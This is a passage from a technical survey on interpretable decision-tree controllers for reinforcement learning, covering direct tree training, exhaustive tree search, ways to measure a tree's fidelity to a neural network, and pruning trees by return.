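If the pole leans 3° to the right but is swinging back left at 60° per second, the left side of the original test is $6 - 24 = -18$, so nearly all of the weight goes to "no", whereas the hardened test gives "yes". The swing contributes far more than the lean in this state, but hardening removes the swing because its weight is smaller. The size of a weight also depends on the units of its input, so rescaling the inputs can change which one is kept.

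The effect on performance varies widely between tasks. Silva and colleagues report the following average returns. In the wildfire task, two drones try to stay close to two spreading fires, and a return closer to zero is better.

| Controller | Cart and pole | Lunar lander | Wildfire tracking | *StarCraft II* task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 500 | 87.7 | −86.7 | 6.6 |
| Soft tree | 500 | 97.9 | −32.0 | 6.6 |
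| Hardened tree | 499.5 | −88.0 | −36.4 | 4.2 |
| Tree copied from recorded actions | 66.3 | −280.9 | −67.9 | −3.0 |

Hardening barely reduced performance on the cart and pole, but on the lunar lander it turned the best controller into one that performs badly. In the wildfire task the hardened tree still did much better than the network, so a readable controller doesn't always perform worse. The hardened tree also beat the copied tree on every task, but the copy is a weak competitor because Silva and colleagues fitted it only once to state-action pairs from their best model, without DAgger's further rounds.

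*Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (Marton, Grams and colleagues, 2024) introduces SYMPOL, a method that avoids hardening by using an ordinary axis-aligned tree throughout training. To answer a test, SYMPOL computes a smooth value and rounds it to 0 or 1. With a lean of 2.5° and a threshold of 2°, the smooth value is $1/(1+e^{-0.5}) = 0.62$, which rounds to 1, or "yes". The rounded answer has a slope of zero, so to adjust the threshold SYMPOL ignores the rounding and uses the slope of the smooth value, 0.235. This technique, called a straight-through operator, lets training adjust the threshold even though the robot acts only on yes-or-no answers.

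SYMPOL can also handle continuous commands, because a leaf can store the mean of a range of commands instead of a single discrete action. A neural network estimates future reward during training, but this doesn't make the policy harder to read because the robot never uses that network to act.

Training is unstable, however. A new test at the top of the tree can send most states down different paths and undo the learning in the lower branches. Marton and colleagues therefore collect more experience between updates as training goes on, and average over larger batches. The engineer also has to choose the tree's depth before training. The trees start out full, and pruning removes branches that no state can reach, leaving about 50 nodes on average.

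Marton and colleagues report that SYMPOL outperforms other tree methods and comes close to unrestricted models in most of their test environments. Their phrase "no information loss" means only that the tree they test is the tree they trained, so a 50-node tree may still be a worse controller than a network. Their main copying baseline is a tree distilled from a network after training. This seems a fair baseline for small trees, because *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) reports that such simple copying performs much like VIPER at that size.

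### Making each test an action

*Iterative Bounding MDPs* changes the task instead of the tree. A Markov decision process (MDP) is the standard mathematical description of an agent that acts step by step for reward. The paper's method, CUSTARD, adds actions that test whether an input is above a threshold to the robot's usual actions. The policy receives only the range in which each input must lie, given the tests so far.

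Suppose a pole leans 5° to the right, and its lean can range from −8° to 8°. The policy can test the lean at a quarter, half or three-quarters of the way through the current range.

1. The policy sees the range −8° to 8° and tests whether the lean is above 0°. It is, so the range becomes 0° to 8°.
2. The policy tests whether the lean is above 2°. It is, so the range becomes 2° to 8°.
3. The policy pushes the cart right. The pole moves, and the range goes back to −8° to 8°.

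The policy does not receive the value 5°, so its push can depend only on the answers, as in a decision tree. To extract the tree, a program gives the policy the full ranges and records its choice. If the choice is a test, the program adds that test to the tree and repeats this for both possible answers. If it is a push, the program adds a leaf. The policy can be a neural network during training, and the extracted tree still matches its behaviour exactly. A small penalty for each test encourages short trees, and a limit on consecutive tests caps the depth.

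*Iterative Bounding MDPs* tests CUSTARD and VIPER on the cart and pole, where the trees could have at most two levels of tests and the maximum return is 200. Three versions of CUSTARD earned between 198.7 and 200, and VIPER earned 200. In a task where an agent makes items that require other items, both methods earned about the same return, but CUSTARD's trees had an average depth of about 4 and VIPER's of nearly 6. VIPER's trees are probably deeper because they copy a teacher's policy, including complications that the task doesn't require.

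### Why reinforcement learning misses the best tree

In *Limits of reinforcement learning for decision trees in Markov decision processes*, Kohler, Akrour and Preux (2026) tested this approach on a task small enough for them to calculate the best tree by hand. An agent moves up, down, left or right on a square of four cells. The goal is the lower-right cell, where the agent stays and earns 1 for every further move. A tree with one test is optimal. It checks whether the agent is in the left column, and moves it right if so and down otherwise.

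Kohler and colleagues' main theoretical point is that training a tree with CUSTARD amounts to finding a deterministic, memoryless policy for a partially observable Markov decision process. The full state of the CUSTARD task includes the actual inputs and the current ranges, but the extraction procedure works only if the policy looks at the ranges alone and always makes the same choice for the same ranges. The task is therefore partially observable, because some of the state is hidden from the policy, and the policy is memoryless, because it uses only what it currently sees. Kohler and colleagues establish this by writing out the definition, after which known results apply.

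Finding the best such policy is NP-hard even with complete knowledge of the task, so no known algorithm solves all cases efficiently. With $|A|$ actions and $|O|$ possible observations, there are $|A|^{|O|}$ policies. The grid has six actions (four moves and two possible tests) and nine observations (the combinations of ranges), so it already has $6^9$, or about 10 million, policies.

Learning from rewards is also difficult because the ranges look the same in all four cells before the first test. Moving down immediately is best in the upper-right cell and useless in the lower-left one, but the policy can't distinguish them. Q-learning estimates a single value for "move down", averaged over the cells the agent tends to be in. This average depends on the policy, so every improvement to the policy changes the values it was based on.

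Kohler and colleagues derive formulas for the value of each policy. In their version each test takes up a time step and earns a reward $\zeta$, and the one-test tree has the value

$$J = \frac{4\zeta + \gamma + 2\gamma^3 + \gamma^5}{4(1-\gamma^2)}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\zeta = 0.5$, the formulas give these values:

| Policy | Value |
|---|---|
| One test, then right or down | 73.9 |
| Sometimes a second, unnecessary test | 73.6 |
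| Endless tests, no moves | 50.0 |
| Always right, no tests | 49.8 |
| Coin toss between right and down, no tests | 98.5 |

The one-test tree is the best deterministic policy in the table, but only narrowly ahead of a larger tree. The coin toss does far better because it reaches the goal without using steps on tests, but it isn't a tree that can be read as a fixed rule. Its advantage comes partly from how Kohler and colleagues set up the task. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* discounts tests separately from moves. If tests carried no penalty and caused no discounting, the one-test tree would have a value of 99.0 and would beat the coin toss. The policy would still have no information about which cell it was in before its first test.

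Kohler and colleagues benchmarked each algorithm on 100 values of $\zeta$ between 0 and 1, with 100 runs per value. The one-test tree is the best deterministic policy at all of these values. The algorithms included Q-learning, the closely related Sarsa, a policy gradient method and "asymmetric" versions of all three, which use the hidden inputs during training. The most common result was a tree with no tests, which Q-learning produced in almost every run at $\zeta = 0.5$. The asymmetric versions of Q-learning and Sarsa found the optimal tree more often than the standard versions, but still not reliably.

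In a second experiment they fixed $\zeta$ at 0.5 and tried many training settings, each for a million steps. Q-learning found the optimal tree in 3% of runs, compared with 50% for finding the best policy when it had access to the actual inputs. These rates include runs with poor settings, so a carefully tuned algorithm might do better than 3%, but the gap is large.

They also tested a task in which the policy labels four points and each new point appears at random. Reinforcement learning consistently found the optimal trees. The policy still couldn't see a point before testing it, but its answers didn't affect which point came next, so the average behind each value stayed fixed. This supports the explanation that hidden inputs cause the failures when actions affect what comes next.

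In supplementary experiments that may not have gone through peer review, Kohler and colleagues tried to reproduce CUSTARD's results on the cart and pole. With the best settings they found, directly trained trees averaged 139 out of 200 with PPO, a common policy gradient algorithm, and 53 with a deep Q-network. A typical copied tree scored 185, and the best VIPER tree scored 200. The best individual trees from direct training reached 175 and 160, but the most frequent ones scored about 10 because they pushed in one direction forever or never stopped testing. These results contradict the near-perfect scores in *Iterative Bounding MDPs*. Part of the reason may be that *Iterative Bounding MDPs* describes forbidding further tests once the depth limit is reached, while Kohler and colleagues ended the episode or subtracted reward. They didn't test whether this explains the difference.

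Kohler and colleagues recommend copying networks or training trees of a fixed shape, as Silva and SYMPOL do, instead of trying to overcome partial observation. Their negative result doesn't apply directly to fixed-shape trees, whose tests use the actual inputs throughout training.

### Searching through small trees

A program can also try out entire trees and keep the best. Demirović, Schilling and Lukina (2025) do this in *In Search of Trees* without a teacher or equations of motion. Their method needs a simulator that always gives the same result for the same start and actions, a list of allowed thresholds, a limit on tree size and one or more starting states. It returns the tree that does best from those starts, or shows that no tree within those limits can do the task, which none of the training methods above can show.

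For a tree shape with $n$ tests, $|P|$ candidate tests and $|A|$ actions, the number of trees is at most

$$|P|^n \cdot |A|^{n+1}.$$

With four inputs, ten thresholds each and two actions, a three-test shape gives $40^3 \times 2^4$, or about a million trees.

The program can skip many candidate trees without running them. Suppose a tree tests whether an input is at least 1, and the smallest value that passed this test during the episode was 2.3. Raising the threshold to 2 would leave every test result unchanged, and the robot would behave identically, so the program goes straight to 3. It also stops an episode as soon as the tree can no longer beat the best one so far.

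For two-level cart-and-pole trees and 100 starting states, skipping reduced the number of trees from 2.2 million to 88,000 and the average time from 7.5 seconds to 1.3. For three-level trees that drive a weak car out of a valley, the search time rose from 6 seconds with five thresholds per input to 446 seconds with twenty. On the cart and pole, finer thresholds sometimes shortened the search. It took 1,420 seconds with ten per input but only 10 with fifteen, because it soon found a tree that balanced the pole for the maximum of 10,000 steps and could stop.

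This method won't extend to the joint commands of a walking robot. With 42 inputs at ten thresholds each and the 531,441 combined commands from the previous section, there are $420^3 \times 531{,}441^4$, or about $6 \times 10^{30}$, possible trees for just one arrangement of three tests. The guarantee also covers only the chosen thresholds and starting states, in a simulator without random disturbances. A tree that is provably best from 100 starting postures might fail from another posture or on a real floor.

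### Why the best copy may not be the best controller

The tree that agrees most with the teacher may not earn the most reward, as in Bastani and colleagues' corridor example. This is especially likely with small trees, because they can't fully reproduce a complex policy.

*Iterative Bounding MDPs* demonstrates the difference with a three-lane road. Lane 1 is safe but gives less reward, while lanes 2 and 3 give more but have potholes. In an invented example with ten stretches of road, lane 1 gives 8 points per stretch, and the other lanes give 10, or nothing where there is a pothole. The teacher avoids the potholes by using lane 2 for five stretches, lane 3 for four and lane 1 for one, and earns 98. A tree with a single leaf must stay in one lane. "Always lane 2" matches the teacher on five stretches but hits potholes on the other five and earns 50. "Always lane 1" matches the teacher on only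 one stretch but earns 80. In the paper's experiments with limited depth, CUSTARD's trees also used lane 1 when they were too shallow to avoid the potholes, while VIPER's trees continued to imitate the teacher and earned less.

Imitating an optimal teacher can still produce a bad tree. In the four-cell grid, all four moves are equally good once the agent is at the goal. If the teacher moves left there, its policy uses three moves (right, down and left). A tree with one test has only two leaves, so it can't copy all three. Kohler and colleagues found that when Q-learning broke ties by always taking the first action on its list, it usually learned this leftward move, and DAgger and VIPER found the optimal tree less often. When it broke ties at random, VIPER found the optimal tree almost every time. Both teachers earned the maximum return, so their returns didn't show that one was harder to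 copy.

### When to train the tree directly

Training a tree directly makes sense only if the tree will drive the robot. If the robot keeps its network, a separately trained tree explains a controller the robot doesn't use, and it may solve the task differently from the network. To find out why a robot stumbled, an engineer needs a tree trained to imitate the network that was running at the time.

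If she is free to replace the network, direct training is most promising when the robot has a few meaningful inputs and the tree must be so small that imitating the network would waste leaves on irrelevant details of its behaviour. With a few discrete actions and a repeatable simulator, she can start with an exhaustive search, which will also show whether the size limit is too strict. With more inputs or continuous commands, current evidence favours SYMPOL over CUSTARD. These methods may work better for a tree that chooses among a few ready-made skills than for one that commands twelve joints.

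She should still train a network and a VIPER tree for comparison. Rudin accepts black boxes as a way to find out what level of performance is possible, and the reproduction on the cart and pole shows that a tree copied from a network can perform the task better than one trained directly. If the VIPER tree does better, it can control the robot itself, and its tests are then the robot's actual rule, just as they would be for a tree trained from scratch. Direct training is the better choice if it gives a higher return at a size she can read, over several training runs and from starting states that neither method has used.

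## Measuring how faithful the tree is

If the network stays in control of the robot, the engineer needs to know how closely her tree matches it. She can compare the two models' actions in the same situations, their returns, or the robot's paths under each. None of these comparisons shows whether the tree tests the features the network's actions depend on, so she must check that separately. A tree can do well on one measure and badly on another, so a fidelity figure means little unless its author says what she measured and in which situations.

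### Agreement on single actions

The simplest measure is the share of test states in which the tree and the network choose the same action. Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026), in *ReShap*, a method for copying game-playing networks into trees and regression models, write it as

$$F = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S} \mathbf{1}\{\tilde{\pi}(s) = \pi(s)\},$$

where $\pi$ is the network, $\tilde{\pi}$ is the tree and $S$ is the set of test states. The term in the sum is 1 if the two actions are the same and 0 if they differ.

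Two policies with continuous commands almost never choose exactly the same one. Lopez-Miguel, Eiter and colleagues (2026), in *ORCAID*, a method for copying such policies into oblique trees, use the mean squared error instead:

$$\text{MSE} = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S} \lVert \pi(s) - \tilde{\pi}(s) \rVert^2.$$

A tree that is 1° off in every state has a mean squared error of 1. A tree that is exact in 99 of 100 states and 10° off in the other has the same error, but it is much more likely to be far off when the robot stumbles.

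Both formulas give every state the same weight. Suppose a wheeled robot drives along a corridor that bends at the top of a staircase. Its network chooses between driving on and braking, and in an episode of 1,000 steps it brakes on five, just before the stair edge. Tree A has a single leaf, "drive on". Tree B brakes on the same five steps, but also on 100 steps in the open corridor, where either action is safe. The robot earns one point for each step before a fall, and without braking it falls at step 605.

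| | Tree A | Tree B |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement on all steps | 99.5% | 90% |
| Agreement on the five braking steps | 0% | 100% |
| Return if the tree drives (network: 1,000) | 605 | 1,000 |

Tree A has the better overall score, but anyone who reads it will conclude that the robot never brakes at stairs. The second row of the table shows this fault, and the engineer can get that row with no extra work by calculating agreement separately for each action the network takes. She should also calculate the score of a one-leaf tree. In *Ms. Pac-Man*, one of Qian and colleagues' networks took the same action in all 173,506 recorded states, so a single leaf matched it perfectly, a result they rightly call uninformative.

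Five braking steps are also weak evidence for tree B. A tree that gets 45% of braking states wrong will still get five out of five right about one time in twenty, because $0.55^5 \approx 0.05$. If the tree made no errors on 30 independent braking states, she could rule out error rates above about 10% with about 95% confidence. Consecutive steps before one staircase are nearly identical, so she needs states from many separate approaches to stairs.

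High agreement per step can also mean low agreement per episode. If a tree errs on 1% of steps and the errors are independent, the chance of a 1,000-step episode without any disagreement is

$$0.99^{1000} \approx 0.00004.$$

If errors were independent, the tree would have to agree with the robot's policy on about 99.93% of steps to have an even chance of getting through a 1,000-step episode without a disagreement. Real errors tend to cluster, because neighbouring states are similar and usually reach the same leaf. A 1% error rate could therefore mean ten consecutive errors in every episode, or errors at every step of one episode in a hundred. The engineer can tell these cases apart by counting the episodes that contain a disagreement.

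### The gap in return

The gap in return is the difference between what the network earns and what the tree earns when each controls the robot:

$$\Delta G = \mathbb{E}[G_\pi] - \mathbb{E}[G_{\tilde{\pi}}].$$

In the stair example it is 395 for tree A and 0 for tree B. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues use the ratio of the returns instead, which should be close to 1 for a faithful copy.

A copy that earns a higher return than the network, as Acero and Li's did, is also unfaithful. Qian and colleagues copied a network trained with deep Q-learning to land a simulated spacecraft. Their decision tree agreed with the network on 78.0% of states and earned 45.6% of the network's return. Logistic regression, which picks the action with the highest weighted sum of inputs, agreed on 73.0% and earned 198.4%. They prefer the regression model here, and treat return as the main measure of a copy and agreement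 as a secondary check. That is sensible for choosing a controller, but the tree's return is about 54% below the network's and the regression model's is about 98% above it, so the tree is the closer match on both measures.

Averages can hide differences as well. If the network earns 100 from one starting state and 0 from another, and the tree earns 0 and 100, the gap in average return is zero. Dahlin, Kalagarla and colleagues (2020), in *Designing Interpretable Approximations to Deep Reinforcement Learning*, compare returns from the same $m$ starting states instead:

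$$\text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\bigl(V_\pi(s_i) - V_{\tilde{\pi}}(s_i)\bigr)^2},$$

where $V_\pi(s_i)$ is the network's return from start $s_i$. In the two-start example this gives 100. Dahlin and colleagues divide the result by the tree's largest absolute return, so that they can compare tasks with different rewards. In their tests on the weak car in a valley, simple agreement on actions predicted a tree's performance better than this measure did. It is also expensive, because every starting state takes two whole episodes.

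Even equal returns from every start don't prove equal behaviour. In a student seminar project, *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation*, Al-Tamari and Kadour (2026) trained a tree of depth 7 to copy a network that balances a pole on a cart. Each step with the pole up earned one point, and both the tree and the network earned the maximum of 1,000 in all 50 test episodes. But the network held the pole almost still with small, smooth pushes, while the tree switched rapidly between pushing left and right and kept the pole rocking. On real hardware that could wear out the motor. (Al-Tamari and Kadour put the rocking at about 0.5 radians either way, which can't be right, because an episode ends once the pole leans more than 0.21 radians.) The reward depends only on whether the pole stays up, so any two policies that keep it up score the same.

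### Divergence of whole trajectories

To detect such differences, the engineer can run both models from the same starting state, with the same random disturbances, and measure how far apart they take the robot:

$$D = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}\,\lVert s_t - \tilde{s}_t \rVert,$$

where $s_t$ is the state at step $t$ under the network and $\tilde{s}_t$ the state under the tree. She first has to put the inputs on comparable scales, or a few metres of position will outweigh any change in joint angle. If one run ends early in a fall, she can keep its last state for the remaining steps.

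In the stair example, tree A's path is identical to the network's until the bend, where the robot falls. Tree B's path departs from the network's early, because each time the robot brakes needlessly it ends up a little further behind. The average $D$ mixes these two kinds of divergence, so a plot of the distance over time is more useful.

The measure can also exaggerate differences. Two robots with the same gait but half a stride out of step have very different joint angles at every moment. Small disturbances can push a walking robot onto a different path even under the same policy. The engineer should therefore compare runs of the network under different disturbances, and judge the tree's divergence against the divergence between those runs. She can also measure quantities that don't depend on exact timing, such as stride frequency or how often the force changes sign. Al-Tamari and Kadour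 used the latter to describe their tree's jerky pushes.

Agreement, return and trajectories are connected by a result in *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026), a study of transformers, the type of network behind language models. For two policies that always choose the same action in the same situation, it comes to

$$|V(\pi) - V(\tilde{\pi})| \le B \min\Bigl\{1,\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} d_t\Bigr\}.$$

Here $V$ is the expected return, $B$ is the difference between the highest and lowest possible return, and $d_t$ is the probability that the tree would choose a different action from the network at step $t$ of an episode the network controls.

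In the proof, both policies start from the same state and face the same random events. As long as they choose the same actions, the two episodes are identical. The returns can differ only if the policies disagree at some step, and then by at most $B$. The probability of such a disagreement is at most the sum of the $d_t$.

The engineer can calculate this bound from logs of the network, without letting the tree drive. If returns lie between 0 and 1,000 and the tree agrees with the network on 99.99% of 1,000 steps, the sum is 0.1 and the expected returns differ by at most 100. With 99% agreement, the sum is 10 and the bound is 1,000, which already follows from the range of returns. The bound treats each disagreement as if it could ruin the whole episode, the same worst case that makes errors compound in behaviour cloning. It is therefore uninformative for tree B, whose return equals the network's.

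Dahlin and colleagues end their study by calling for measures that focus more on "closed-loop" behaviour, in which a controller's actions determine what it observes next. Agreement on a fixed list of states does not measure this. The omission may not matter for a tree that only explains single logged decisions, but it matters a great deal if people use the tree to predict what the robot will do over the next ten seconds.

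### Faithfulness to reasons

Rudin's warning that a surrogate can give false reasons for correct predictions applies even when the tree agrees with the network in every state the robot visits. Suppose the network in the stair example brakes when a downward-facing sensor detects a drop. In the building where the robot works, every staircase also has a yellow warning strip along its edge, and the robot has an input for that too. Both inputs separate the data equally well, so CART may split on either. If it splits on the strip, the tree agrees with the network in every recorded state but gives the wrong reason for braking.

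| Drop | Strip | Network | Tree that tests the strip |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | brakes | brakes |
| no | no | drives on | drives on |
| yes | no | brakes | drives on |
| no | yes | drives on | brakes |

Only the first two rows occur in the building, so more driving there won't produce the other two. The engineer has to create those herself by changing one input and keeping the other fixed. She can lay a strip on flat floor, or edit the strip out of recorded inputs and run the network on the edited inputs. The second method is safer because no robot has to drive towards an unmarked staircase.

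Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) proved in *How do I fool you?* that an explanation can have perfect fidelity and still mislead people about whether to trust a model. They demonstrated this with a bail-decision model that used race and gender. Legal experts were 9.8 times more likely to trust the model after seeing an explanation that left both out.

A real example comes from the video game *Pong*, where the opponent's paddle follows the ball with a short delay and the correlation between their heights is above 99%. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) trained a network on the positions of objects and the distances between them, then copied it into a tree with VIPER. The tree based its moves on the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. The researchers then made the opponent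 invisible while it went on playing. Scores dropped to the level of random play, both for the trees and for networks that had learned from screen images.

The tree correctly showed that the policy depended on the opponent's paddle. A tree that tested the ball's height would have looked far more sensible and agreed with the network almost as often in normal games, but it would have been wrong. Importance maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most influence a network, had marked the player, the ball and the opponent alike, so they did not reveal this reliance. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) describes the same reliance in a separately trained network that received only six numbers as input.

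An intervention can create situations so strange that the network's response to them reveals little. A *Pong* network might fail when the opponent is removed simply because it has never seen a screen without one. Delfosse and colleagues also built a gentler version in which the opponent stays visible but stops moving after it returns the ball, which is enough to break the correlation. On a robot, changing a joint's angle without changing its recorded velocity may describe an impossible motion. The engineer should change inputs together if physics links them, and separately if they are linked only by her test surroundings.

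Methods that avoid all strange inputs can't separate the effects of correlated ones. Qian and colleagues explain their networks with Shapley values. An input's Shapley value is the average change it makes to the output when the inputs are revealed one at a time, in every possible order. To stay realistic, they fill in the unrevealed inputs with values from states that the policy visits. In the stair example, the network brakes on 0.5% of steps, so the expected output before any input is revealed is 0.005. If the drop is revealed first, the output rises to 1, and the strip adds nothing. If the strip is revealed first, the output also rises to 1, because in this building a strip always means a drop. Each input therefore receives half the credit, although the network ignores the strip.

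Interventions can also show which parts of an explanation need the closest checking. *Prism* (2026) studies agents that use learned concepts to choose moves in the board game Go. One test overrides the active concept in 500 states with five alternatives each and counts how often the move changes. Another replaces all the moves made under one concept with random legal ones. This lowered the win rate by 9.4 percentage points for the most frequently used concept, which was active in 33.0% of states, but by 48.2 points for a concept active in only 15.4%. An engineer could similarly randomise the actions at each leaf of a tree in a simulator, then concentrate her tests on the leaves where this lowers performance the most.

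### Which states to test on

All of these measures depend on the states used to compute them. For a surrogate, the states the network visits are the obvious choice, because those are the ones the surrogate has to explain. Qian and colleagues collect theirs from 1,000 episodes per game. The engineer should hold out whole episodes for testing. If she holds out random steps instead, nearly every test state will have a neighbour in the training data a fiftieth of a second away, and the tree will look more faithful than it is.

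Measuring faithfulness on the states that the tree itself reaches is essential if the tree will control the robot or predict its path. These states matter less for a surrogate that explains logged decisions.

Disturbed states lie between the two, and they are the best source of near-falls. Al-Tamari and Kadour add random noise to the network's actions, which pushes the pole towards falling, and record how the network recovers. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues group the visited states into clusters and add noise to the cluster centres. The clustering keeps the most common situations from dominating the data. Both methods were used to build training data, but they work equally well for a test. The robot can reach every state produced by noise in the actions, whereas noise in the inputs may produce an impossible posture.

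An even grid gives equal weight to all parts of the input space, but agreement on it may not reflect how well a tree performs. Dahlin and colleagues used a grid with 100 values for each of the car's two inputs, or 10,000 states. For pole balancing, they found no clear relation between agreement on the grid and performance for some of their trees, possibly because a good controller rarely visits many of the grid's states. A grid is also infeasible for a walking robot with 42 inputs, since even two values for each would give about 4.4 trillion states.

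Real trials include sensor noise, weather and other things a simulator leaves out, but they may cover fewer situations. Gavriilidis, Munafo and colleagues, in *A Surrogate Model Framework for Explainable Autonomous Behaviour*, tested a tree both in simulation and in real trials. Their teacher was a deterministic program, not a neural network, that steers uncrewed boats. The tree predicted which of six behaviours a boat was performing, such as surveying an area, holding position or avoiding an obstacle. It had five inputs, including the current objective and whether the boat had found an obstacle, and at most 15 leaves.

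In ten simulated missions with 5,056 recorded states, the tree was right 89.8% of the time. In a trial with two boats on the Charles River in Boston, with 1,331 states, it was right 99% of the time. These figures aren't directly comparable because the trial never used the hold-position behaviour, one of those the tree confused with others in simulation. An invented example shows how much this can matter. If a tree is right 99% of the time on five behaviours and 50% of the time on holding position, and a boat holds position in 18% of simulated states, the tree's overall accuracy is $0.82 \times 0.99 + 0.18 \times 0.5 \approx 0.90$. Without that behaviour, the same tree scores 99%.

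Gavriilidis and colleagues think that the errors arose because the tree's inputs left out part of the program's internal state. A neural network with the same five inputs scored 89.9%, practically the same as the tree, which supports this explanation. In one simulated case, the boat had already begun its survey, but an input still had the value for travelling, so the system reported to the operator that the boat was moving towards the survey area. The report was fluent, and nothing in it would have warned the operator that it was false.

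### Scoring the tree that people read

A fidelity score should describe the tree that the reader receives. Qian and colleagues print their trees cut down to three levels to fit on a page, but their agreement figures and returns come from the full trees, so readers don't know how well the printed versions match the network. The engineer can score the short tree too and compare the two scores to see how much fidelity was lost in the cuts.

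Qian and colleagues also ran a study in which 50 people saw four situations from *Ms. Pac-Man* together with a decision tree, and had to work out which action the tree would choose. The researchers recorded the answers and the time taken, and asked for a trust rating from 1 to 5 at the end. An answer counted as correct if it matched the tree's output, so the study measured simulatability. A participant could get all four right even if the tree were a poor copy of the network.

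The inputs were 16 numbers that a network had extracted from the screen, with names such as "feature 12". People can compare such a number with a threshold without knowing what it stands for. The materials are also inconsistent. The questions list values for features 2, 4 and 12, but the printed tree begins with a test of feature 13, so it is unclear which tree the participants read. Even without this problem, four questions about one game would be weak evidence.

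### A protocol for reporting fidelity

An engineer who hands over a tree as an explanation can report its fidelity in seven steps:

1. Name the exact network and the exact tree, and say which of them controls the robot. Score the tree in the form in which people will read it.
2. Give the source of the test states (the network's episodes, the tree's, disturbed ones or real trials) and a separate score for each source. Keep whole episodes out of training.
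3. Report agreement for each action and for each dangerous situation, with the number of independent cases. Put the score of the best single-leaf tree beside it.
4. Report the share of episodes without any disagreement.
5. If the tree can drive in a simulator, run it and the network from the same starting states. Report the difference in return for each start, and the distance between the paths over time. Include the network's divergence from itself as a baseline.
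6. List the inputs that move together in the data. For each pair in which the tree tests one input, change one without the other and report whether the network's action and the tree's action still match.
7. List the behaviours and conditions that the tests didn't include, such as holding position on the Charles River.

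## How large a tree the robot needs and how large a tree a person can read

An engineer can often make a decision tree more faithful by letting it grow, but every extra leaf adds to what a person must read. She therefore needs to know the smallest tree that can do the robot's task and the largest tree a person can follow. If the smallest tree that does the task is too large to follow, she has to give up some performance or some readability. Researchers have used many simulations to measure how large a tree the task needs, but they have mostly assumed how large a tree a person can read.

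### What 1,024 leaves can do

Ringer and Tokic, in a preprint still under revision, copied networks for ten simulated tasks into trees and allowed every tree up to 1,024 leaves. These are six of their results, with the standard deviation after the ± sign:

| Task | Return of the tree | Return of the network |
|---|---|---|
| Mountain car | −102 ± 11 | −101 ± 10 |
| Swimmer | 355 ± 2 | 355 ± 2 |
| Lunar lander, on-off engines | 233 ± 58 | 149 ± 34 |
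| Lunar lander, adjustable engines | 236 ± 96 | 262 ± 64 |
| Half-cheetah | 5,023 ± 356 | 8,898 ± 124 |
| Two-legged walker | 1,815 ± 1,061 | 3,917 ± 401 |

The swimmer is a simulated robot with 8 inputs and 2 motor commands, and its tree matches the network's return. The half-cheetah and the walker each have 17 inputs and 6 motor commands, and their trees reach only 56% and 46% of the network's return. Ringer and Tokic think the limit on leaves is probably the cause.

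Whether 1,024 leaves are enough also depends on the return at which the walker's task counts as solved. Ringer and Tokic set their own threshold of 1,500, while Kohler and colleagues use 2,000 in their 2025 evaluation of distilled policies. The tree's average return of 1,815 falls between the two, and with a standard deviation of 1,061, many of its episodes probably score below 1,500.

How well a half-cheetah tree scores depends heavily on its teacher, the network it copies. Ringer and Tokic's tree, with at most 2,047 nodes, scored higher than Bastani and colleagues' tree, with 9,757. But it fell much further short of its own network, which scored over twice as high as theirs. Neither result shows how many leaves a half-cheetah needs.

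### Pruning until the return drops

CART doesn't stop when a tree is good enough for the task, so Ringer and Tokic prune their trees afterwards. They tried three methods. One limits the depth, and another stops splitting where nearly all the states in a node have the same action. The third, which did best on most tasks, removes the branches that the robot uses least:

1. Let the tree control the robot, and count the visits to each node.
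2. Remove a batch of the least visited nodes.
3. Run the smaller tree and accept it if its average return is high enough.
4. If it isn't, split the batch in half and try each half separately.

After each step the program also merges neighbouring leaves that hold the same action, which makes the tree smaller without changing what it does.

The smaller tree passes step 3 if it earns at least

$$R_{\min} = \min\bigl(\max(R_{\text{last}} - \Delta,\; \Phi),\; R_{\text{base}} - \Delta\bigr).$$

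Here $R_{\text{base}}$ is the return of the unpruned tree, $R_{\text{last}}$ is that of the last accepted tree, $\Delta$ is the loss allowed in one step, and $\Phi$ is a fixed floor on the return. Suppose the unpruned tree earns 200, $\Delta$ is 10 and $\Phi$ is 140. If the last accepted tree earned 180, the next must earn at least 170. Small losses can add up over several steps, but no accepted tree can earn less than 140. If the last accepted tree earned 230 by luck, the next still needs only 190.

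For the lander with adjustable engines, Ringer and Tokic report these steps among others:

| Leaves | Return |
|---|---|
| 1,024 | 236.5 ± 95.5 |
| 654 | 219.0 ± 125.5 |
| 126 | 163.5 ± 149.8 |
| 116 | 137.9 ± 164.4 |
| 33 | 194.1 ± 119.0 |
| 32 | 206.4 ± 91.0 |
| 31 | 168.2 ± 157.2 |
| 29 | 185.3 ± 130.5 |

The 32-leaf tree reaches 200, the official threshold for solving this task, with a thirty-second of the original leaves and 87% of the original return, but this result may be due to chance. The trees with one leaf more and one leaf fewer both miss the threshold, and the standard deviations are very large. Ringer and Tokic don't give the number of episodes behind each average. If it was 100, as in the benchmark by Kohler and colleagues that inspired theirs, a standard deviation of 150 gives a standard error of $150/\sqrt{100} = 15$ points. A difference of 10 points between two trees could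 then easily be chance, and the best average among many trees is likely to be partly luck. The engineer should test the 32-leaf tree again on new episodes before she relies on it.

Pruning by return also works better for a controller than for an explanation. In the previous section's stair example, the robot rarely brakes, so the braking branch is among the first that the program tries to remove. The return then drops, and the program puts the branch back. But suppose the network also slows down beside a certain door, with no effect on the return. Removing the branch for this doesn't lower the return either, so the program leaves it out, and the pruned tree no longer shows something that the network does. The engineer therefore has to measure the fidelity of a pruned surrogate again, even if its return hasn't changed.

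### Forty thousand small policies

Kohler and colleagues didn't prune large trees. They fixed the sizes in advance and trained about 40,000 policies: roughly 35,000 for classic control tasks such as the cart and pole, 5,000 for simulated robots and 400 for Atari games. The policies were linear rules, small neural networks, and axis-aligned and oblique trees with 4, 8, 16, 64 or 128 nodes. (They also give a limit of two leaves per node, so their largest trees may have had up to 256 leaves.)

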